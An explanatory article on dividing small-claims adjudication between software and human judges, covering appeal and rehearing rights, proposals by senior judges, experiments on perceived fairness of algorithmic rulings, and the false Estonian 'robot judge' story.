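# AI first-instance rulings with a right of human appeal, and other ways of sharing adjudication between machines and judges

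## How small civil claims are decided and where software can enter

Courts in most countries run a cheaper and quicker procedure for small civil disputes, such as an unpaid invoice, a deposit kept by a landlord or a parking charge. Governments, judges and private companies have proposed, and in some places built, hybrid designs, which divide the work of deciding these claims between software and people. Software may give the first ruling, with a human judge hearing the case only if a party asks. It may also sort the claims, draft a ruling for a judge to approve, or issue an order to pay that becomes binding if the debtor does not respond.

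Supporters of such schemes point to the cost and delay of ordinary courts. Critics often accept the complaint about delay but ask whether the right to reach a human corrects wrong rulings or exists mainly on paper. That depends on procedural details, above all who has to act, by what date, at what price, and what happens if nobody does. A claim over a single unpaid bill illustrates most of these.

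### An unpaid bill of 900 euros

A plumber in Tallinn repairs a bathroom and sends a bill for 900 euros. The customer does not pay, and the plumber goes to court.

He starts with a written claim. Estonia's *Code of Civil Procedure*, published in English in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, requires him to set out what he wants from the court, the facts behind it, and the evidence for each fact. He also states whether he accepts a decision on paper or wants a hearing. The court then serves the claim, formally delivering the papers to the customer, and tells her that she must answer in writing by a set date and that it may rule against her if she doesn't.

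If she answers, her reply must contain her whole case, including whether she admits the debt, what she disputes, and her evidence on each point, such as photographs of a pipe that still leaks. She can also bring a counterclaim or ask for a hearing. In England and Wales, a defendant has 14 days to pay, admit the claim and ask for more time, dispute all or part of it, or do nothing, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025).

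When a defendant does not respond to a claim, as very often happens, the court can give a default judgment. In England and Wales, 93 per cent of the 1.2 million judgments in 2025 were default judgments (Ministry of Justice, *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly*, 2026). Estonia has made default judgments easier for claimants to get. For claims from before 2013, a court could give one only if the claimant asked for it, under the transitional rules in Riigi Teataja. Today a claimant who does not want one must say so.

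The plumber can enforce a default judgment like any other ruling, even though nobody has asked whether he finished the repair or agreed the price beforehand, because the defendant, the one person with a reason to raise those points, was absent. She may have stayed silent because she owes the money, because the papers went to an old address, or because she did not understand them. Legal systems commonly let a defendant ask the court to set a default judgment aside, but she has to find out about it and make the request.

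Suppose instead that she defends the claim. A court then decides it at first instance, meaning before any appeal. Estonian courts may use a simplified procedure for claims of up to 3,500 euros, or 7,000 with interest and other additions. According to *Small claims*, in the European e-Justice Portal's pages on Estonia, the judge can then set different deadlines, accept unsworn statements, gather evidence on the court's own initiative, skip the hearing, and give judgment without reasons. The court may also relax the rules on delivering later documents, but not those on delivering the claim itself. It must still tell the parties that they have a right to be heard, and must hear anyone who asks, though not necessarily at a hearing.

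The English counterpart is the small claims track, generally for disputes worth up to £10,000, with hearings of about an hour. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) gives a median wait of 41 weeks from the start of a claim to trial for April to June 2026. Most disputes end before trial. For the same quarter, the Law Gazette (2026) reported 82,000 defended claims and 12,000 trials, across small and large cases. The trials mostly concern claims from earlier quarters, but the gap is wide enough to show that a large share of claims are settled or withdrawn.

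### What the losing side can ask for

Say the judge finds for the plumber. The customer can appeal by asking a higher body to change the ruling, usually within a deadline, for a fee and on stated grounds. The European e-Justice Portal lists Estonia's requirements for an appeal in the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border cases in the EU. The customer must name the legal rule that the first court breached, or the facts that it established wrongly or inadequately, and explain how the error came about. If her photographs are new, she must explain why she didn't produce them the first time. Unless she asks for a hearing, the appeal court assumes she agrees to a decision on paper. She pays the same fee as the claimant paid to start the case, adjusted for how much of the ruling she contests.

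Some places allow no appeal over sums of this size. In Dubai, a single first-instance judge's ruling is final for claims of up to 50,000 dirhams, according to *Dubai Court Case* (2026), a guide by the law firm Leaders Advocates.

A rehearing gives the customer far more, because a new judge hears the whole case afresh, without relying on the first ruling (lawyers say "de novo"). The customer would not have to find a mistake. She would bring her photographs, and the plumber would have to prove his bill again. The distinction matters a good deal when software gives the first ruling. Someone who must identify an error needs to know how the software reached its result, which a bare figure of 900 euros doesn't show. A right to a rehearing lets them ignore the software's reasoning.

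Judicial review is narrower than either. A court checks whether a decision was lawful or reasonable. This would apply to the plumber's bill only if, for example, a parliament moved small claims from the courts to a public tribunal. The reviewing court would not decide whether the customer owes 900 euros. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice lists three main grounds: the body acted outside the law, it made a decision that no reasonable person could have made, or it followed an unfair procedure. A claimant needs the court's permission to bring the case, must apply promptly and within three months at the latest, and should normally have used any right of appeal first.

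If the judgment stands and the customer still does not pay, the plumber can ask an enforcement agent to collect the debt. English courts can send bailiffs to take and sell the customer's belongings, order her employer to deduct the debt from her wages, or secure the debt against her property. An Estonian court using the simplified procedure may make its ruling enforceable without delay, so the money can leave her account before an appeal court reviews the case.

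The plumber also had a shorter route available from the start, the payment order. This is an enforceable order to pay, which a court issues on the creditor's statement without examining evidence, unless the debtor objects. Estonia has payment orders for claims of up to 8,000 euros, according to *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*, a notice from the law firm NJORD. The debtor can object with a short statement, which stops the order and sends the case to ordinary proceedings. The debtor does not have to show that anyone made a mistake, since nobody has yet judged the dispute.

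### Four ways to divide the work

Software has already changed how claims arrive. Large creditors in England and Wales, such as credit card issuers, utilities and debt recovery companies, can send their claims in bulk to a central processing service, and the Ministry of Justice says that one national centre now issues 99 per cent of money claims. People without lawyers can use chatbots to draft their filings. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state describes litigants who used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. Not every increase comes from chatbots, though. Legal Futures reports that new county court claims in England and Wales reached a record 571,250 in April to June 2026, and the ministry attributed the rise mainly to parking charges on private land.

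Faced with such numbers, a court or a legislature can bring software into the decision itself in four basic ways.

| Design | What the software does | What triggers human attention | What happens if nobody asks for anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Software rules, a person hears the case on request | Gives the first ruling | A party's request for an appeal or a rehearing | The software's ruling stands |
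| (b) Software drafts, a person signs | Writes a draft ruling | Every draft, since none takes effect without approval | A person still has to approve or reject the draft |
| (c) Software guides and sorts, a person decides | Helps the parties set out the dispute, directs it to the right procedure | Every dispute that needs a ruling | A person still decides, if need be by default judgment |
| (d) Software issues an order that stands unless someone objects | Produces a payment order from the creditor's statement | The debtor's objection | The order becomes enforceable |

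The designs differ most in the last column. Where a person comes in only on request, as in (a) and (d), a customer who leaves her post unopened loses 900 euros without anyone looking at the bill. An ordinary court might well have given a default judgment against her too, so the loss of human attention is greater for a customer who answers the claim. In an ordinary first-instance court a person would read her defence as a matter of course, but under (a) this happens only if the software rules against her and she then asks for it.

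That objection would be weaker if the customer had knowingly chosen the software rather than learned of it from the ruling. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has said that some form of automated determination might become acceptable for low-value civil disputes, especially if the parties agree to it, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*.

Sign-off requires a person to approve every ruling that software drafts, but this may not avoid the problem if the person does not read the drafts closely. Lord Sales warned in the same remarks of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He thinks the danger grows as the software improves, because a person supervising a machine that is usually right may become a rubber stamp. He also expects judges who stop researching and writing for themselves to lose some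 of their critical ability, which would make their approval worth less over time.

A case from Sardinia shows how hard it is to tell from outside what a judge contributed. A justice of the peace in Oristano, who handles minor civil cases, left part of a chatbot's reply in a ruling. RMF24's *Sędzia wkleił dialog z AI do wyroku* quotes the passage, in which the chatbot offers to write a paragraph in the style of a judgment that fits the approach the judge wants to take. The losing company appealed, but the appeal court in Cagliari upheld the ruling, reasoning that traces of a chatbot conversation do not prove that the judge handed over the reading of the law, the weighing of evidence or the decision. The company has gone on to Italy's Supreme Court. According to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge’s dialogue with AI*, an Italian law of 2025 allows AI in the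 courts only for preparatory work. The quoted passage suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach and wanted help with the wording. If the judge had instead asked the chatbot who should win and deleted the exchange, the company would have had no evidence of the chatbot's role on which to base an appeal.

In the guiding and sorting design, a person still makes the ruling, but the software can influence it, for instance through which questions an online form asks the parties. The line between guiding and drafting is not always clear. Law360 reports that American judges and court staff are experimenting with AI to help with debt collection cases, while insisting that it cannot replace human judgment. Whether such an experiment belongs under (b) or (c) depends on whether the software writes any part of the ruling. A scheme can also combine designs, using software first to guide the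 parties and later to draft.

### Rule-based systems and language models

The phrase "AI judge" covers two different kinds of software. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For the plumber's bill, it might order the debtor to pay 900 euros plus statutory interest if the claim is for a fixed sum, the due date has passed, the creditor reports no payment, and the debtor has not objected within the time limit. The same input always produces the same result, and anyone with access to the rules can trace which conditions led to it. Many schemes that newspapers have presented as artificial judges work this way and use no machine learning.

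Such a system cannot judge whether the plumber did the work properly unless somebody turns that question into boxes to tick. Its rulings also depend entirely on the information it receives. If the customer paid in cash and the plumber reports no payment, the system will order her to pay again, even though it applies every rule correctly.

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can write summaries, reasons and draft rulings. Unlike a rule-based system, it does not follow conditions that someone has written. It can take in the plumber's invoice, an angry exchange of emails and a description of the leaking pipe, and produce a page that weighs them as a court would. That makes it usable in disputes about facts, where a rule-based system can do little, but it also makes different mistakes. Its answer may change with the wording of the question. It can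 state a fact that is nowhere in the file or cite a case that does not exist. The judges whom Law360 interviewed already see such problems in papers from litigants, including invented citations in faultless grammar and, in one instance, a document that cited the law accurately, but none of it was relevant to the case. The reasons a model writes also may not reflect how it reached the result.

The two kinds of software therefore need different checks. A judge can review a rule-based order by comparing the input with the facts and asking whether the rule fits the situation, which may take a few minutes for a 900-euro invoice. Errors are harder to locate in a fluent draft from a language model, so a judge who wants to be sure of it has to go back to the invoice, the emails and the photographs.

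## Proposals for AI rulings with a right to a human appeal

Several judges have publicly argued that software could give the first ruling in some disputes, with a person available afterwards. Their proposals differ on which cases the software would handle and what would cause a person to step in. Only one proposal, from California, specifies what that person would read.

### From online courts to machine rulings

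The proposal grew out of a more modest one. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, argued for years that a court is a service and need not be a building, most fully in his 2019 book *Online Courts and the Future of Justice*. In the basic version of his online court, the parties to a low-value dispute submit their arguments and evidence electronically, and a human judge reads them and rules. Software helps people work out whether they have a claim and how to put it. This is the guiding and sorting design, so nobody has to appeal from a machine to reach a human judge. Susskind also predicted that AI would later change the courts much more deeply. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes him as a lone voice on that subject at a time when the general feeling was that robots would never replace judges.

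Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, said in February 2020 that he could not rule out that AI might settle some matters from beginning to end, a year after press reports of an Estonian robot judge that never existed. He had in mind standard matters in which the law leaves the decision-maker no discretion. People would be involved only "in disputes or appeals", according to the English version of the remark in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026).

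It matters whether a dispute or an appeal brings in a judge. If a judge steps in whenever the parties disagree, the software handles only uncontested matters, much as a court issues a payment order that an objection then stops. If a judge steps in only on appeal, the software decides contested cases too, and the loser has to ask for a judge. The customer with the leaking pipe would go straight to a judge under the first reading, but under the second it depends on whether her case counts as standard. Whether a plumber did a sound repair is a question of fact and involves no discretion in the strict sense, yet few lawyers would call it standard. Kõve's short remark does not settle the point, or what a judge would look at on appeal.

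### Machine rulings by agreement

Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued more directly for machine rulings in minor disputes in his lecture *Justice for all, justice for the accused*. He estimates that people and businesses there get into some 15 million disputes a year, and he thinks it wrong to spend the same resources on the smallest as on the most serious. He says most people will accept a rougher solution for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions. He expects them to want machines for their minor disputes once they see how much time and money they would save.

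He cites eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year, each within 48 hours and at no cost. This is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that people use a quick private process for small purchases, but a buyer who dislikes the result can generally still go to court. It also doesn't show how many of those disputes a machine decided, or how many losers thought the outcome was right.

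Vos considers two ways of keeping a judge involved. In the first, judges could decide with advice from AI, but he objects that checking the advice would use up the time it was meant to save. In the second, machines could decide at first instance "with appeals to human judges". He says this raises problems about where to draw the lines, but he does not elaborate or say whether the appeal judge would rehear the case or only look for errors in the machine's ruling.

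His preferred safeguard is consent. He argues that people have a fundamental right to have other people determine final outcomes, unless they have accepted another method in advance. A second lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), adds that they should give up a human ruling only with fully informed consent, and only after Parliament has legislated following a careful debate. He would keep human judges for final appeals about a person's basic legal rights. As an example of what a machine might do, he cites a French report that recommends considering algorithms for compensation claims, since he regards calculating personal injury damages as largely mechanical once the software can read every recent award.

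Those conditions are in tension with his forecast in the same lecture that courts will at first use machines only by agreement, but that agreement "will rapidly become automatic". Because small claims trials take so long to arrive, many people will accept a machine's ruling this week without thinking much about what they are giving up. The longer the wait for a judge, the less their agreement shows that they trust the machine. Vos has not softened the condition since. Sinha (2026), in *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, reports that he told Australian lawyers in August that they must resist autonomous machine rulings without the parties' fully informed consent.

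A legislature could keep human judges for every final appeal, as Vos wants, and still leave most losing parties with only a machine's decision, because the machine's ruling stands if the loser does not appeal.

### The agentic referee

Karin Schwartz, a California trial judge, described the most detailed of these schemes in *The agentic referee* (2026), published in a legal newspaper in September. She applies it to discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand documents and answers from the other. When they disagree about what they must hand over, one side files a motion and a judge goes through the contested demands, sometimes dozens or even hundreds of them. In the department Schwartz ran until recently, the first free date for hearing a motion was more than four months away.

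Under her proposal, both sides would agree to send the motion to a legal AI system that the court had vetted. The system would receive the same papers as a judge: the complaint, the motion with its exhibits, the other side's response and the reply. It could not look for facts outside those papers, and it could rely only on legal sources that someone can check. It would propose a ruling on each demand, with reasons, and both sides would see exactly what it had produced. Either side could object to any part, and a judge would decide that part afresh.

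Unlike a debtor's objection to a payment order, an objection here reopens only the rulings that a party challenges, but those rulings get something close to a rehearing. Schwartz thinks the judge would get a handful of disputes instead of the full list, each already examined by lawyers with a strong incentive to find mistakes.

She offers no trial run to support this prediction. Her article mentions no fee or penalty for objecting, so a party that lost on twenty demands could object to all twenty and leave the judge with most of the original work. The cost of writing objections, and a lawyer's wish to keep the judge's goodwill, would discourage some of this. The judge would also see a reasoned answer to each disputed point before deciding it, which encourages automation bias even when the rules require an independent decision.

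Schwartz spends much of the article on a conflict between her proposal and existing rules. California requires court policies to make judges and staff take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output they use. If this means that a judge must check the whole proposed ruling before the parties see it, she writes, most of the benefit disappears. She argues that vetting the system beforehand, letting both sides look for errors, and having a judge rule on their objections might together count as reasonable steps. She notes that parties in California can already agree to send disputes to a human referee, on terms that go further than her proposal.

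She excludes the gravest rulings, such as those that end a party's case as a punishment. She also excludes cases in which one side has no lawyer or is clearly outmatched, because the scheme depends on both sides being able to scrutinise the result. This leaves out much small claims work, including the case of the plumber's customer if the customer has no lawyer. Her reasoning applies equally to any scheme that relies on an ordinary person to notice the software's mistakes.

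### Lord Briggs and the flood of claims

Briggs's speech to a civil justice conference in Oxford in May 2026 is the fullest account of why judges are considering machine rulings. He says anyone with reasonable computer skills can now describe a grievance to a chatbot, in any order, and get a passable statement of claim, free or for a modest subscription. The statement may contain mistakes and invented cases, though he expects better software to remove them, and it only has to be good enough to start a case. He therefore predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers.

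He welcomes this as access to justice, provided the courts can keep up. A chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it and rule on it. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, and hiring more judges might have paid for itself. The pandemic wiped out the surplus, so the money would now have to come from taxpayers, who he thinks will put the backlog in the criminal courts first. He also rejects raising court fees to limit claims, citing the Supreme Court's 2017 decision against the government's employment tribunal fees.

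The remaining option is AI. Judges can use it to summarise files, do early research, check the grammar of a draft and manage cases, and Briggs does not object to these uses. But people would still run the process, and he says the gain would fall far short of what the flood will require. So the courts must ask whether AI should replace the judge in some cases.

The weakest part of his argument is that he gives no figures for the size of the flood of claims or for how much time assistance could save. The government attributes most of the recent rise in claims to parking charges, and most judgments are default judgments, which take little of a judge's time. More defended claims would be a heavier burden, and chatbots may well bring those too, since a customer who would once have ignored the plumber's claim can now ask a chatbot to write her defence.

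Briggs then guesses where the public would draw the line. He formed his view in discussions during a review of the civil courts that he completed in 2016, and still holds it. He thinks the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay. But he thinks people would for now prefer a human if their liberty, home or access to their children were at risk, or if they faced financial ruin, because judges dispense equity and mercy as well as justice. He places the threshold somewhere in between, and calls it hard to define and likely to move. He does not say whether the loser in the kettle case could appeal to a judge.

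Briggs calls the choice between human judges and AI a democratic question because it depends on what the public wants and how much tax it will pay for human judges. He thinks judges should speak up about what would be lost, but shouldn't decide whether they or robots rule on people's disputes. For the public to choose, it has to know what is going on. Briggs doubts that litigants who expect a human judge really get one if the judge only approves an AI's plan and reviews its draft. He describes Brazil's rules as an example of the choices to be made. Judges there may decide whether to mention AI in a written ruling, but the court's internal system must record that they used it.

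He also does not think court rules alone can keep the matter under democratic control. Judges swear an oath and answer to professional standards, but the AI platforms belong to a few large, mostly American corporations that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. He wants the country to settle its principles early because of his experience with online courts. In 2016 he recommended a committee to write their rules, and by May 2026 it had not issued any final rules.

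Vos would put the question to the parties to a case, while Briggs would put it to taxpayers in general. Most taxpayers do not expect to be sued, so a majority could choose cheap machine rulings for small claims without expecting ever to receive one.

### Do people mind a machine less when less is at stake?

Experiments can partly test the guess about the kettle. If it is right, people should see a machine as nearly as fair as a human when it decides a refund, but much less fair when it decides a prison sentence.

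Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran a test that comes close. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, sampled to match the US population, and gave each of them one short story. In each story, a man asks for a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and loses. The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

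Over all three stories, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that an outsider could follow. The averages for each story follow from the paper's regression results:

| Story | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a $2,500 camera | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
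| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap grows with the stakes, as Briggs would expect, but the differences between the stories are small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that they found no evidence of a larger human advantage in the serious cases, but the study was not precise enough to rule one out. Its standard errors are compatible with a sentencing gap anywhere from about 0.25 points smaller than the refund gap to 0.65 points larger. The refund result fits Briggs's view less well, because even there people rated the algorithm as significantly less fair. However, the refund was for a $2,500 camera, and no story involved a trivial sum, such as the price of a second-hand kettle.

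The ratings also depend on more than whether a human or a machine decides. People rated an algorithm that gave Smith the maximum sentence as fairer (4.42) than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund (3.59). They may have disliked the camera shop's terms, which forced him into arbitration, or thought he deserved his money back.

In March 2021 the same researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing and understandable reasoning each added about 0.29, so an algorithm that offered both scored roughly as well as a human who offered neither. Beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, its thoroughness for 27 per cent, its understanding of Smith's perspective for 12 per cent, and Smith's chance to voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These shares depend on a statistical assumption that the researchers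 admit they cannot verify. If they are roughly right, people mostly worry that the machine will get the case wrong. Offering an appeal, which exists to correct wrong rulings, might therefore narrow the gap, but neither experiment included one.

### Later experiments, and what they leave out

Later work has focused on adding a human to the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. They also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to a seminar notice in the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Even with minimal review, adding the human closed the gap completely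 among White and conservative participants and partly among others.

People in these experiments responded to whether a judge was involved, and hardly at all to how much the judge did. This should worry supporters of sign-off as much as it encourages them, because a court could win back people's confidence with a judge who barely looks at the draft, a risk the researchers call "human-washing".

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Their 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human ones and hybrid decisions as about as fair as human ones, though a sample that small could miss a modest difference. Giving better reasons may also make AI rulings seem fairer. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) ran an online experiment with 4,250 people on decisions about refugee placement, daycare places and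 university admissions. Reasons written for the individual case raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and largely closed the gap. These were decisions by public authorities, however, so the result may not carry over to a court deciding between two opponents.

None of these experiments compared a machine ruling that the loser could appeal to a human with one that the loser could not appeal. That comparison would come closest to testing the proposals of Kõve and Vos. The results on human review are a poor substitute, because sign-off means that a person looks at every case, if only briefly, while most losers with a right of appeal would know that a judge was available but never meet one. People might value knowing this almost as much as an actual review, or they might discount it because they doubt they would ever appeal. Even if they do value it,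 their ratings would not show that appeals correct wrong rulings, since participants in the review experiments gave full credit to a judge who did very little.

Hypothetical cases have other limits. Participants in the John Smith experiments judged someone else's loss, with no money of their own at stake. They did not have to choose between a machine's ruling now and a judge's many months later, so the experiments cannot test Vos's prediction that speed will win people over. The researchers told participants that the algorithm was highly competent, which real litigants could not take for granted. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether Smith had had a hearing, which probably blurred the measured effects.

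Rating a procedure as fair is also different from deciding to accept a ruling, pay or appeal. Someone might consider a machine less fair than a judge and still choose the machine for a dispute over a kettle because it is free. Another person might rate a procedure as fair because it allows an appeal, and then miss the deadline for appealing.

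## The Estonian robot judge that never existed

The best-known example of machine rulings with a right of appeal to a human is an Estonian system that was never built. On 25 March 2019 the American magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. Almost three years later Estonia's Ministry of Justice called the article misleading. By then journalists, lawyers and academics in several countries had described the robot judge as real, and some still do.

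### What Wired reported

Legal Cheek, a British news site for lawyers, gave one of the more careful summaries. Citing Wired, it wrote that justice officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system for claims under 7,000 euros. The software would analyse legal documents and other relevant information and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. The project was at an early stage and would probably begin later in 2019 with a pilot on contract disputes.

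IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was equally cautious, writing that Estonia hoped to launch the robot judge, which would be able to rule on small claims once it was designed. Neither summary mentions a deadline or fee for the appeal, or explains whether the human judge would rehear the case or only check the software's ruling for errors.

In these accounts, unnamed justice officials asked for a robot judge to be designed. Velsberg was the only official named, and his remarks quoted in Legal Cheek are about the size of the civil service. He wanted the government "to be as lean as possible" and thought AI could keep services good with fewer staff. According to IAPP, he worked at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, while the Ministry of Justice would have been responsible for a project in the courts.

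### From a request to a working court

Other writers soon dropped the qualifications. *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019), posted on Bournemouth University's blog four days after the Wired story, listed the AI judge alongside government systems such as software that checks satellite images to see which fields need cutting. It also credited Velsberg with driving the project.

Victor Tangermann wrote in *Estonia is Building a "Robot Judge" to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, on the technology site Futurism, that the ministry had "officially" asked for the design. The World Economic Forum reprinted his text the same month as *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog*, which gave the story more authority. Tangermann mentioned neither the 7,000-euro limit nor the pilot. He also described the safeguard differently, writing that a human judge would be able to revise the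 software's decisions. That could mean a judge checking every decision, which would be closer to sign-off than to an appeal.

On 10 April the story reached the Canadian legal press. Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*, began with the ministry's request to Velsberg but ended by referring to "Estonia's adoption of an AI judge". In the Dutch legal press, Engelfriet wrote that the ministry wanted a digital court that could issue judgments fully automatically.

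By June a Romanian newspaper, Libertatea, was reporting that the robot judge was already at work. Archip (2019), in *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!*, reported from the home of "the world's first robot judge", and her headline added that AI was deciding the simplest civil cases and that people contested only 10 per cent of them. The scheme had not started, so the figure could not have come from it. Her headline more likely refers to payment orders, which Estonian courts did issue by computer and to which debtors can object.

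Two later versions went further. A post on HackerNoon, a site for contributors' articles on technology, changed the small claims to crimes causing less than 7,000 euros of damage and had the software decide guilt. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* claimed that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019, but named no participating court and no case that the software decided. It also quoted Velsberg as wanting to "eliminate the human element", a much starker aim than a lean government.

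Academic writers also repeated the story. *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023), a policy brief that followed a workshop with Estonian judges, notes that both newspapers and researchers advertised Estonia as the first jurisdiction to introduce AI judges. *Artificial Intelegent pada Sistem Peradilan*, an Indonesian law paper by Ramadhan and Setiawati, uses the development of the Estonian robot judge as its case study and sets out to assess whether using AI judges in Estonia's courts is legal. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, a recent law article, gets the story right, describing the robot judge as media speculation that the Estonian government later corrected.

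### The denial

On 16 February 2022, after what it described as a lot of questions, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a correction, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry said there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector, and that it was not developing software to replace human judges in small claims or other court cases.

The ministry said it wanted to automate the steps of court procedure, including procedural decisions where possible, and to replace paper and electronic documents with data that would itself have legal force. It also planned to automate the payment order procedure further. Court officials still ran that procedure, but the existing system already produced and sent out all the documents, and nobody had to sign them. The ministry had only two machine learning projects, one to transcribe hearings and the other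 to remove personal details from published rulings. It did not rule out using AI later to assist judges and court officials.

The ministry had an interest in playing the story down, but other evidence supports its account on the main point. Cantero Gamito and Gentile report that Ivo Pilving, a judge of the Estonian Supreme Court, also explained that the ministry was not creating a robot judge. Earlier evidence comes from the software company Net Group, which would have liked the idea. In the *Yearbook of Estonian Courts 2019*, it mentioned the Wired story and the worldwide response to it, then asked whether an AI judge could make independent decisions in Estonia "under certain, limited conditions". It was inviting Estonian judges to discuss the possibility, which would have been odd if a pilot had been running in their courts.

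The ministry's claim that there was not even an ambition is harder to accept in full. In the same statement, it said that the payment order procedure could become "autonomous" in the future, and a payment order is enforceable. The ministry could fairly answer that such an order does not settle a contested dispute. But it did not say whether anyone had ever asked Velsberg for a design, so officials may have discussed the idea informally and Wired may have mistaken the discussion for a project. No evidence has emerged that officials took the idea any further.

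### Why people believed it

Many of the details were true or nearly true. Velsberg was a real official with a programme of government AI projects. IAPP, summarising Wired, counted 13 cases in which software had taken over work from Estonian government staff. Estonia was also known abroad for its digital identity cards and online public services, so a digital judge seemed a natural next step.

Estonia's courts were also under real pressure, although "backlog" is a misleading word for it. Net Group wrote that the country had as many judges as twenty years earlier but twice as many civil cases, mainly because of simple debt claims. The courts were still getting faster. The average length of civil proceedings fell from 156 days to 99 in five years, according to a government factsheet cited by Cantero Gamito and Gentile. Lawyers elsewhere may have read the story with their own courts in mind.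 Vasdani compared Estonia's backlog with Canada's, where parties in one region of Ontario had to wait eight months for a longer family hearing, and called the idea of an AI judge very attractive.

The design was also plausible. It applied only to small sums and would start with contract disputes, and anyone unhappy with the result could appeal to a human, which addressed the most obvious objection in advance.

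Estonian computers did produce binding orders in small money claims, but they did not weigh evidence or decide who was right when, for example, a customer said a repair was faulty. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (Härmand 2023), a study by an Estonian judge, dates the semi-automatic procedure for small claims to 2006 and notes that an automatically generated payment order is a final decision. According to the ministry, about half of all civil cases went through the payment order department in 2022.

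Estonians themselves sometimes blurred this distinction. Net Group called payment orders the trailblazer for an AI judge, and suggested similar systems for child maintenance, default judgments, quick loans and compensation from airlines. The chief justice, Kõve, had a much more modest aim. In February 2019, the month before the Wired article, he told judges he hoped for software to help them keep track of large cases.

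### What Estonian courts use now

According to the Blavatnik School of Government, Estonian courts were using AI mainly for support tasks by March 2026. Salme, a speech recognition system, transcribes hearings within seconds with a reported accuracy of about 92 per cent, and clerks correct the text where necessary. Krat removes personal details from judgments. At first it misidentified names, addresses and identity numbers, so court staff had to recheck its work, but its error rate has since fallen. An assistant being tested in the digital case file can summarise one document at a time.

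None of these tools decides who wins, but the clerks' corrections matter because an error in a transcript could affect a ruling if a judge relied on it. Payment orders are the closest Estonia comes to automated decisions. Software prepares the order from the information supplied, and people still handle certain tasks, such as deciding whether the court has jurisdiction and making sure the debtor receives the papers. Parties can read in the official description that the procedure is expedited, but it does not expressly mention that a computer largely produces the initial decision.

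| Function | Status by March 2026 | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | In use | Clerks correct the text |
| Removing personal details from rulings | In use | Court staff checked the early output |
| Payment orders | In use, partly automated | Officials deal with jurisdiction and service |
| Summarising a document in the case file | In testing | The user asks for the summary |
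| Drafting rulings in standard cases | Planned | The judge must check the draft and may change it |
| Ruling on a contested claim without a judge | Not planned | Judges keep final responsibility |

Estonia's courts also see themselves as less advanced than Estonia's reputation abroad suggests. In March 2024, five years after the Wired article, the Supreme Court of Estonia sent the authorities in Singapore a letter, *Co-operation regarding the use of artificial intelligence* (2024). The court wrote that it was approaching Singapore because people often cited the country as one of the most forward-thinking in the world, and that an Estonian working group was still exploring the options.

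### What the courts plan to do by 2030

The working group's subject became part of the Judicial Development Plan 2024–2030, which the council that administers the courts approved in autumn 2024. Leichter-Tammisto notes that judges and court officials drafted the plan, whereas ministry officials had drafted earlier ones. A senior ministry official still sat on the steering group with Kõve, according to the Supreme Court of Estonia's *Arengukava keskendub inimesekesksele ja tehnoloogiliselt edumeelsele kohtule* (2024).

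The plan has two stages. The first is achievable with existing technology, according to the English text in *Expression of Interest in Estonian Digital Court Training Programs* (Reisberg, 2025), a letter from the Supreme Court. The courts would use AI or automation in the technical work of the payment order department, and would replace written claims in simpler cases, such as child maintenance, with online forms that guide people through questions. The information system would fill in templates for rulings and write the more typical procedural documents in full. AI would also answer simpler everyday requests, but anyone could choose to deal with a person instead.

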